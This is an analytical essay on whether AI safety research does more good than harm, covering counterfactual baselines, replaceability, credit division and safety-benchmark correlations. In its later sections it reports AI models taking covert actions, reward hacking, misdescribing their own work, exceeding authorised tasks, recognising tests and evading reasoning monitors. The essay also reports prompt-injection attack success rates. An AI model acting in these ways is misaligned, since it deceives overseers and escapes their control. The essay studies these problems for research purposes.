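# Is AI safety research net positive compared with no research at all?

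## What does "net positive" mean, and compared with what?

AI safety research is technical work to reduce harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a trained model), robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are odd or hostile) and evaluations (testing what a system can do and how it behaves). Training a chatbot to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes is safety research, and so is checking whether a new model could break into a hospital's computers.

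People who do or fund AI safety research often call it "net positive", meaning that its benefits exceed its harms. This is open to doubt even though the research is meant to be protective, because some people in the field suspect that safety work has sped up the technology it set out to make safe. Elias Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, doesn't think the field has done net harm, but he put the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at only "maybe 60%". He said he held that figure very loosely, and it covers governance and activism as well as technical research.

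"Net positive" also implies a baseline: benefits exceed harms relative to some other way things could have gone. Speakers rarely say which baseline they mean, and much of the disagreement about safety research comes from people using different ones.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Capabilities are the things AI systems can do, such as writing a working program or planning a chemical synthesis, whatever the purpose. Capabilities research tries to increase them.

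A capabilities externality is an increase in AI capabilities, or in the pace of AI development, that safety research causes as a side effect. Suppose a safety team finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. The model is now less likely to do something its user didn't want. It is also a better product, so it earns more money, which pays for a larger model. According to Schmied, people used to raise this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, training a model on human judgements of its outputs) and now raise it about interpretability and evaluations. He also counts indirect effects, such as safety programmes whose trainees end up building stronger models. How much safety research accelerates AI development is an empirical question that is hard to answer.

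A result has dual use when it can be used for both protection and harm. For example, a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards helps the developer repair them, but it also helps an attacker who gets the list before the repairs are made. This differs from a capabilities externality because the leaked list does harm without making any model more capable.

Timelines are estimates of how long until AI systems with a given level of capability exist. Someone who expects an AI that can run a research laboratory alone by 2029 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2045. People also say that research "shortens timelines" when it brings such systems closer. Many in the field count that as a harm because it leaves less time for protective work.

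Two people can agree on every effect of a project and still disagree about whether it is net positive, because they weigh those effects differently. When Jamie Harris replied to Schmied that safety work may have delayed AI's benefits, Schmied answered that the delay was unimportant from a longtermist perspective, which gives most weight to the very long-run future. Harris agreed from that perspective but noted that the delay might still be a significant harm, as a patient waiting for a drug would presumably agree.

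### Three baselines

The standard way to assess a public policy is to compare it with what would happen without it. Under both the 2003 US guidance on estimating the effects of regulations and a revision proposed in 2023, agencies should compare a regulation with a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of the world without it (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). The forecast has to account for changes in markets and other rules, and for some firms already complying. British officials who use the Treasury's Green Book likewise compare a project with "continuing with business as usual", the magazine Prospect reports.

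The equivalent here is the no-research baseline, the world in which the safety research in question, or all safety research, never happened. AI companies in that world would still have built models, and they would have had their own reasons to fix at least some of the models' faults.

A hypothetical researcher spends a year on a method for finding faults in trained models. On some agreed scale, the method prevents 5 units of harm, but it also helps AI companies build stronger models sooner, which causes 2 units of harm. Compared with doing nothing, the project has a net benefit of 5 − 2 = +3.

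But the researcher would otherwise have spent the year on something else. Suppose she could have worked on another safety problem, where the benefits minus the harms came to +6. Compared with that, her project scores 3 − 6 = −3. The −3 measures a missed opportunity rather than damage, since her method is as good as before. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to fundraisers in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so £1,000 that a fundraiser brings in would most likely have reached some other charity eventually. The fundraiser does good only if her charity makes better use of the money than the other one would have.

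Now suppose that other groups were working towards the same method, and that without her they would have supplied 80% of the benefit a little later. They would have caused none of the harm, perhaps because they would have kept the part that interests AI companies to themselves. She then adds only 1 of the 5 units of benefit but causes both units of harm, so her score is 1 − 2 = −1. With these numbers, the project is net negative if others would have supplied more than 60% of the benefit and none of the harm.

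### Replaceability

The last comparison depends on replaceability, the extent to which others would have done the same work if you had not. The standard illustration, which 80,000 Hours popularised, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have held the post and saved many of those patients, so her choice of career saves fewer than 100 additional lives.

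It is hard to say how much smaller. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours withdrew the simple version of its own argument and apologised for having presented it. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary and leave the post empty. The person who gets a job is usually the best candidate and may do it much better than the runner-up, who does something useful elsewhere. The article concludes that the typical size of the effect is highly uncertain, and that people had misused the idea both to dismiss the good that a job does and to excuse the harm.

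Both mistakes are easy to make in arguments about safety research. A defender of the invented project might say that AI companies would have found the capability insight anyway, so the harm hardly counts, while taking full credit for the safety benefit. With 80% of the harm replaceable and none of the benefit, the score is 5 − 0.4 = +4.6. A critic can make the opposite assumption and get −1, as above. If others would have supplied 80% of both, the project scores 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, which is smaller than the original +3 but still positive. Replaceability can turn a positive score negative only if it discounts the benefit more heavily than the harm, so anyone who appeals to it needs to estimate both discounts. 80,000 Hours illustrates a moral objection to discounting replaceable harm with the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It is still wrong for you to shoot the victim a moment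 earlier, and this is also true under most non-consequentialist theories of ethics.

When someone else would have made the same discovery, they would usually have made it later, so a researcher's contribution is often easier to measure as time saved than as a percentage. The forum post *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* gives the example of oxygen, which Carl Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered independently in 1774. The discovery had an enormous influence on chemistry, but by this measure Scheele contributed only about two years of earlier knowledge. Another forum post, *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, concludes that researchers who want to make a difference should study "singular" discoveries, which nobody else was close to making. Side effects can be measured the same way. A capability insight that a competitor would have published next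 month does a month's worth of harm, while one that nobody else was close to may do years' worth. Originality therefore makes a safety result more valuable but also makes its by-products more harmful.

Work that achieves its goal can still be net negative if it displaces better work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR herself. She revives the victim but permanently damages his spine, when the paramedics would have revived him without injury. A safety team does similar harm if it solves a problem poorly and displaces a better team that was about to start.

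It is probably sensible to follow what the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, recommends for uncertain cases in regulation, and compare the options with each of several baselines. The philosopher Alastair Norcross goes further. He holds that no act is harmful taken by itself, and that we can say only that it leaves a person worse off than one alternative and better off than another. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him, on which it makes sense to call some acts harmful without qualification. We don't need to settle this dispute to assess safety research, because "+3 compared with nothing, −3 compared with her best alternative" is a definite claim on either view.

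### Four readings of a general verdict

"Safety research is net positive" is a claim about a whole field. It can mean that all the research so far has, in total, done more good than harm, that the average project does, that the next project will, or that every project does.

If nine of a field's ten projects each score +1 against the no-research baseline and the other scores −5, the total is +4. The field has done more good than harm, even though one of its projects has not. A positive total, however large, doesn't show that a particular project did more good than harm, though people defending a project may be tempted to argue that it does. Similarly, one notorious piece of research that backfired doesn't show that the field as a whole did harm.

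The mean value of a project, here +0.4, always has the same sign as the total, so calling it positive adds no new claim. But by "average" people often mean the typical project, which can be positive even when the total is negative. If the one bad project were a −10, the typical project would still be a +1, but the total would fall to −1. When harms are rare and large, a researcher can see that nearly all her colleagues are doing useful work and wrongly conclude that the field is net positive.

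Adding up the value of each project also assumes that the projects don't overlap. Suppose two teams independently find the same repair, worth 5. Compared with a world that lacks only one of the teams, that team's work is worth zero, because the other team would still find the repair. But compared with a world that lacks both, their combined work is worth 5. The objection that someone else would have done the work is therefore much weaker against the whole field than against any one of its members, because if all safety research disappeared, the only people left to replace it would be those who weren't already doing it.

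A funder or a student choosing a career cares mostly about the next project, and the record of past ones can mislead them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an analysis published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a problem that each extra unit of research has a k/z chance of solving, where z is the total investment so far and k is a constant. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, an extra unit of research now is worth kB/z, so doubling the total investment halves the value of the next unit. On his figures (k of 1/15, and a return of 3% from doing the research later instead), extra spending now stops being worthwhile once the total reaches about twice B.

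His model leaves out harms, but they are easy to add. Suppose the first project in a field brings a benefit of 10, the second 10/2, the third 10/3 and so on, and each does 2 units of harm. After six projects the benefits total 24.5 and the harms 12, for a net total of +12.5 and a mean of about +2 per project. The seventh project brings a benefit of 1.4 and does 2 units of harm, so it is net negative. Real research is less regular, and a late project sometimes opens up a new line of work and is worth more than anything before it. The example shows only that a field can be net positive in total while its next project is net negative.

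A verdict on the next project is a forecast, which can be favourable because the project will probably do good or because its expected value is positive. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and whom Schmied quotes, thinks the odds that his own work turns out to do good are worse than 51 to 49. He nevertheless calls AI safety "a great cause to work in". These views are consistent, because a 51% chance of +100 against a 49% chance of −100 has an expected value of +2, which beats many safer projects. Conversely, a project with a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −2 will probably do good but has an expected value of −0.2. A report that somebody is "60% confident" in safety research therefore doesn't show how large the good or the harm would be.

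### Differential technological development

Differential technological development, a well-known idea, avoids much of this difficulty by setting a less demanding standard. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) and described the policy as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

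He begins by arguing that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

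Bostrom's argument leaves out a world without the dangerous technology, because he doesn't think that world is possible. The principle can therefore rank projects, but it can't establish whether any of them is better than doing nothing. Suppose project A brings protective technology forward by four months and dangerous technology by one, while project B brings each forward by two. A rightly ranks higher because it gives more protection and less danger. Whether A is worth doing at all depends on how many months of protection it takes to make up for one month of danger. If the answer is three, A scores 4 − 3 = +1. If it is five, A scores 4 − 5 = −1, and both projects do harm, though B does more. The ranking is enough for a funder who has to spend her budget on one of the two, but a funder who could keep the money needs this number, which the principle doesn't supply.

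Bostrom came close to setting a zero point. He wrote that developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral from a security perspective, unless countries "we identify as responsible" carry them out, in which case they are an advantage. By that rule, B scores zero and A scores well above zero. But whether two advances count as equal depends on the units chosen, and that choice determines how much defence offsets a given amount of offence. It isn't clear that a month of vaccine research and a month of weapons research are equal in any relevant sense.

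In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen disputes the premise about bans. He points out that the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar but still leave him better off, and that opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology despite their commercial promise. If he is right, slowing the dangerous technology is a more serious option than Bostrom allowed, and the comparison with doing nothing becomes relevant again.

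Nielsen's larger complaint is that people cannot agree on which technologies are the protective ones. He gives five examples:

- The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can devastate a country, and its purpose is to make sure that nobody attacks.
- Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield was defensive on its face, yet many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely.
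- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments a hold over people's minds.
- Vaccines protect, but a state that denies them to one group has turned them into a weapon. (Nielsen tends to think that vaccines clearly come out on the protective side, but he can imagine someone disputing it in particular cases, such as a vaccine developed as part of a biowarfare strategy.)
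- Geoengineering looks to some people like a remedy for climate change, while Bostrom himself, in 2019, warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own.

Nielsen found that well-informed people often rejected the idea that these cases were ambiguous at all, and then gave opposite answers.

The most awkward example is in the founding paper, where Bostrom (2002) listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that getting it early would help protect against other risks, particularly nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders how much such classifications depend on which danger people are discussing at the time.

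Nielsen thinks the category works well enough for present-day technology, since fire-retardant building materials and better aircraft engineering plainly reduce risk. It is less useful for the long-run effects of new technologies, which Bostrom designed it for, and Nielsen recommends that independent people regularly re-examine each classification. Alignment research shows why. He calls successful alignment work an example of differential technological development, but says in a footnote to the same notes that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence and may have done harm.

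## What would have happened with no safety research?

Comparing safety research with no research requires deciding what to remove from the hypothetical world. It could be the papers, the people who wrote them, or the whole movement concerned with AI risk, including its donors and campaigners. Each choice removes different benefits and harms.

### Removing the papers, the researchers or the movement

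Suppose the researchers still existed and had jobs, but nobody had produced the results in their papers. The world would lack particular training methods, published attacks and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models). AI companies would have built substitutes for the ones they needed, so much of the loss would be temporary. Any insights in the papers about making models more capable would also come later, if at all.

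A lot depends on what safety researchers would have done instead. Many people who can do alignment research can also do capabilities research. If they had done that, AI would have progressed faster with less protection, so their safety work looks more valuable than it would if they had all worked outside AI.

Without safety researchers, their work outside research would be missing too. Safety staff inside AI companies test models before release and argue with colleagues about whether to release them, and much of that never appears in a paper. Others start organisations. Gray Swan (2026), which tests AI models for safety and security, traces its founding to Carnegie Mellon University researchers who specialised in those subjects. It now runs a community of more than 23,000 "red-teamers", people who attack models to find their weaknesses. Without the founders, that community would be smaller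 or somebody else would run it. Some safety researchers have also spent part of their careers making models more capable, and that work would be missing as well.

Removing the movement also removes the donors, the training programmes, the campaigners, the independent testing organisations, part of the case for government AI safety institutes, and the AI companies founded by people worried about AI risk. It may also remove some important early capabilities research. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj gives the example of scaling laws, which let a developer predict how much a language model will improve as it grows. A small group of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, worked these out early. henryaj thinks that without them, companies would not have wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars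 on a training run. The post makes a similar claim about RLHF, though people dispute whether others would have invented RLHF anyway. henryaj admits that the counterfactual is unknown and that all this might have happened regardless.

Without the AI safety movement we got, a different one might have formed. The forum writer evalu imagines one that worried less about extinction and more about everyday harms. evalu thinks we are probably better off with the actual movement, but doesn't find it clear-cut.

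The papers could have done good even if the movement as a whole did harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the papers prevented 5 units of harm and caused 1, while the movement, including the papers, prevented 8 and caused 10. Removing only the papers would make the world worse by 4 units, while removing the whole movement would make it better by 2. Evidence that members of the movement sped up the growth of language models therefore counts against the movement, but not against a paper on how to stop a chatbot from helping a poisoner, unless that paper depended on the movement in a way that made the harm unavoidable.

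### What companies would have done for money

Even without a safety movement, AI companies would know that customers dislike faulty products. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong files, or reports running a test it never ran, will lose business for its maker. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. They cover what Gray Swan calls "enterprise AI risks", including cybersecurity, data protection, content safety and bias. Nvidia presumably took part because businesses ask about these risks before they buy.

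Companies have a weaker commercial motive to make AI safe when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. In narrow commercial terms, a person who gets useful help planning a poisoning is a satisfied user, so the company's reasons to refuse him come from the law, its reputation and its ethics. The motive is also weaker when nobody can see the fault, either because a model conceals its mistakes well or because existing models are too weak to show it. Some protections also make the product worse. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) is safer if it often stops to ask permission, but people pay for agents so that they don't have to keep answering questions.

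Sceptics think that commercial motives and ordinary public concern would have produced most of what the AI safety movement takes credit for. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) credits the people who worried about AI early with taking its progress seriously when others dismissed it. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that they changed anything. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) had long since made rogue AI familiar, so popes and UN officials might well have spoken up anyway once chatbots became impressive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has worked on alignment for about 25 years, but an outsider would struggle to name a breakthrough. Interpretability has an obvious market, since few businesses want to rely on a system that nobody understands.

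Defenders reply that the movement staffed independent evaluators and government institutes, often with people who took lower pay to work there. They argue that doing this work earlier has value even if it would have happened eventually. They also point to AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, pioneered this work when probably few customers were asking for it.

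The sceptic can fairly object that a well-staffed institute matters only if it reduces harm. Defenders answer that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so nobody could have prevented one. That is reasonable, but it means they cannot cite a prevented catastrophe as evidence. The sceptic's case seems strong for faults that customers notice and much weaker for dangers that are hidden, fall on outsiders or lie in the future. Assessing it further requires knowing which safety properties improve on their own as models become more capable.

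### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily common safety benchmarks allow safetywashing, which means presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety.

They began by giving each model a single capabilities score. They collected the results of 26 chat models (models trained to act as assistants) on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the score.

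They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of data varies most. Here the direction amounts to a list of 12 weights, one per benchmark. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, the score of model i is

Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ,

which means multiplying each of the model's 12 results by its weight and adding them up. If the weights were all equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. In the actual data, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B Chat −1.86 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat −7.56. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models, which is a lot for 12 different tests. Models that are good at one of them tend to be good at the others.

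Next, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on safety benchmarks, flipping the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For each benchmark they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score, which compares the order of the models on the two measures and ignores the size of the gaps. It is 100% if the orders match, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four are out by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80%.

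For scale, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
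| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Answers language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
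| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

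Around half of the benchmarks tracked general capability closely. Using each model's training compute instead of its capabilities score gave similar results (for example, 81.6% for ETHICS and −91.1% for the biology test).

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlate with capability. ANLI and GCG both test robustness, and the same arguments support working on both, but ANLI scores correlate strongly with capability and GCG scores correlate negatively. Calibration is a clearer example, because two measures of it give very different results. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 95.5% for the Brier score, which includes a term that depends on accuracy, and only 20.1% for a measure that leaves this term out. If one student is 90% sure of every answer and gets 90% right, and another is 60% sure and gets 60% right, both are perfectly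 calibrated. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better.

If scores on a benchmark rise with general capability, they would probably have risen without any safety research. Suppose a company's new model scores 65 on a truthfulness test, up from 50, and other models of the same capability score about 62. The company could have gained about 12 of those 15 points by training a larger model without employing any safety researchers. Safety research could account for at most the other 3.

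For the negative benchmarks, the same reasoning favours safety research. Without safety interventions, more capable models knew more about biological weapons and flattered their users more. With no safety research, these problems would get worse as AI improves, unless companies acted for other reasons, so protective work can achieve more.

One objection is that all 26 chat models had already been through training that owes something to safety research, so comparing them can't show what would happen without it. Ren and colleagues partly answer this with tests of base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The correlations were weaker but still high, at 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench. Large models also tend to come from rich companies, which can afford more safety staff, so some of the apparent effect of scale could be due to their work. Because the method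 only compares rankings, it can show that truthfulness rises with capability but not that it rises fast enough to be safe.

The results are from 2024, and the models tested were far weaker than those of 2026. Ren and colleagues expected the correlations between benchmark scores and general ability to shift, and they advised developers to recheck benchmarks as training methods changed. They thought ANLI, for example, might have measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models. They left out interpretability and several other areas that had no established benchmarks. A low correlation also didn't show that a benchmark was good.

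They say safetywashing arises because work by a well-known safety researcher tends to count as safety work whatever it contains, companies like to look responsible, and grant applicants describe their projects in terms that funders want to hear. If many papers labelled as safety research are really capabilities research, removing them would reduce protection less than their number suggests, and would slow AI down more.

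### Improvements that scale doesn't explain

Comparing one model's behaviour before and after a safety intervention is the clearest way to rule out scale as the explanation. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other goal. Existing models rarely scheme this elaborately, so the study measured "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

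The researchers wrote a short set of principles against such behaviour and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about them before acting. They tested both models in 26 sets of scenarios that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. The training didn't change the size of either model, so scale can't explain the reduction.

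The main caveat is that the models could often tell they were being tested, and the training made them more likely to mention this in their reasoning. Models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of the test, and more when they were made less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test, and nobody knows how large a part. Some serious failures also remained after the training. The researchers could study test awareness only because the models wrote out their reasoning in readable language, which future models may not do.

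Even if the whole reduction is real, it shows only the effect of the training. OpenAI sells these models and has some reason to want honest ones, so it might have developed similar training without a safety movement. But customers would often miss these faults, and the commercial motive to fix a fault is weakest when customers don't notice it.

Evidence from comparing different models is harder to interpret. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy, which had worsened with capability in the 2024 data. Something other than scale presumably helped, though this is the developer's account of its own product. A year later OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its model Sol. Astra differs from Sol in more than its safety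 training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to that training.

Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026, compares models from several developers. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

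Market pressure alone doesn't seem to explain these gaps. All four companies sell general-purpose models to customers who dislike faked results, yet the rates differ by a factor of almost 80, so developers' choices evidently matter. But the tracker doesn't show which choices, the test has only 25 scenarios, and Flash models are Google's lighter line. Good results on one kind of safety also don't seem to guarantee good results on another. Google did best on a different test, which measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the most vulnerable model, one of Nvidia's.

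### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Safety research can also change which models reach the public. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The model sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

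Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. This makes the case more informative than most. Alignment tests gave OpenAI a reason to withhold a model that a company looking only at capabilities would have released as an improvement.

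The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The company had also paused training its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and had recently resumed it with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, so users don't appear to have lost much by waiting.

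It is less clear whether the new model behaves better. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that level scores amount to a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. However, in Gray Swan's independent test, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking that iAfrica reported.

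The tests kept a worse-behaved model from being released to the public, and its replacement behaved roughly as well as the model already on sale. Some of this might have happened without alignment research, since ordinary product testers could have noticed an agent misreporting its own work. They would have been less likely to notice if the reports were plausible.

### Dividing the credit

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra probably depended on several things, so it should not be counted as a benefit of safety research alone. Somebody had to have devised tests that could detect the faults, and somebody with authority had to be willing to act on the results. OpenAI was also under scrutiny that month for its security incidents, and without that pressure the company might have gone ahead with the model.

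Suppose the testers, the executives who acted and the outsiders who applied pressure were all necessary to the decision that kept the model off the market, and call the benefit of that decision 1. Without any one of these groups, the model would have gone on sale, so by the counterfactual measure each is responsible for the whole benefit. Their contributions add up to 3, although only 1 unit of good happened. Each group's claim is true, but if each reports its own figure to its own donors, donors will count the same benefit three times.

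The Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation, avoids the double counting. For each order in which the three causes could arrive, the rule credits the benefit to the one that arrives last. Each cause comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. The rule also handles the opposite case, in which two teams independently find the same repair. Each team gets half the credit, rather than the zero it would get under the counterfactual measure.

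These shares depend on who counts as a necessary contributor. If the model's engineers and the company's investors were also necessary, the testers' share falls from a third to a fifth, even though their work hasn't changed. The shares also don't show what would happen if one contributor stopped. If the tests were necessary and nobody else would have paid for them, a donor who stopped funding the testers because they had earned "only a third" of the credit would lose the entire benefit. The counterfactual measure is the right one for funding decisions, provided that nobody adds up the results for different contributors.

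The same reasoning applies to harm. henryaj calls early work on scaling laws essential to building dangerous AI, and perhaps it was, but so were fast chips and billions of dollars from investors. Someone who blames the safety movement for all the harm of large language models, because they would not exist without it, should also give it full credit for every protective decision that would not have happened without it, while someone who divides the blame among all the necessary causes should divide the credit too.

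## How much does safety research speed up AI?

Nobody has measured how much safety research as a whole has sped up AI progress, which we would need to know to divide the blame for the speedup. Researchers can test whether a particular method makes models more capable, or estimate the field's total effect from guesses about its size and influence. So far, people have mostly used the tests to argue that safety research should avoid making models more capable. The estimates have mostly been used to argue that some speedup is acceptable.

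### The balance between safety and capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers measure how their methods affect capabilities as well as safety. They note that a smarter model avoids more accidents but can do more damage if it has the wrong goal or works for the wrong person. So a method that improves a safety score only by making the model smarter has an uncertain effect on safety.

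Such a gain may also be no more than ordinary progress would have brought. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, preferably without advancing general capabilities.

They give examples of capabilities work that helps safety. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before it learns a particular task, makes models both more accurate and more robust. An agent that understands the world better can do more and is less likely to cause harm it didn't foresee. A system that plans further ahead can pursue harder goals and may take more care to avoid irreversible steps.

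Safety work can also improve capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that training on users' preferences, as in RLHF, does this because users prefer smarter models. They suggest teaching models more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. Truthfulness is a mixed case. A model can become more truthful by being right more often (accuracy), by being only as confident as it should be (calibration), or by reporting what it actually believes (honesty). Accuracy is plainly a capability, so they advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

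They recommend that a team report, besides its safety results, how its method affects some measure that tracks general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in a model's training. Models that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better, so a team could claim progress on safety just by building a better classifier. But detection can also improve without much gain in accuracy.

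Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems can be studied without doing this, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and use the results later. Hendrycks and Mazeika are also sceptical of teams that say they must win the race to build powerful AI because they have the purest motives.

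### What it would cost to avoid side effects

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on RLHF, thinks it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety only to slightly delay the adoption of AI. Unreliability is a major obstacle to using AI, so any robustness method that works on real products will make them more valuable. Work on honesty has a similar effect, since a company like Google can't easily deploy a system that confidently states falsehoods. A strict rule against such work would leave researchers with the problems that customers haven't noticed. Companies have the least reason to solve those problems, which is one reason to concentrate on them, but a safety field that worked on nothing else would be much smaller.

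Defenders of the proposal answer that Christiano's idea of a side effect is too broad. They worry about general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning, not everything that makes AI worth more money. By their standard, most research on resisting hostile inputs has no side effect, because it doesn't improve accuracy on ordinary inputs and sometimes reduces it. They accept that companies deploy systems sooner when the systems seem safe, but consider this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They may be right, but the recommended test doesn't measure this effect, because a method that leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged can still bring in revenue that pays for a larger model.

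The literal ratio of safety to capabilities is also a poor guide. Suppose project P produces one unit of safety and no capabilities, while project Q produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities. Assume a unit of either takes about the same labour. P's ratio is infinite and Q's is only 10, yet Christiano prefers Q. He would score a project as its safety progress minus X times its acceleration of AI, where X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. P then scores 1 and Q scores 10 − X, so Q is better if X is less than 9.

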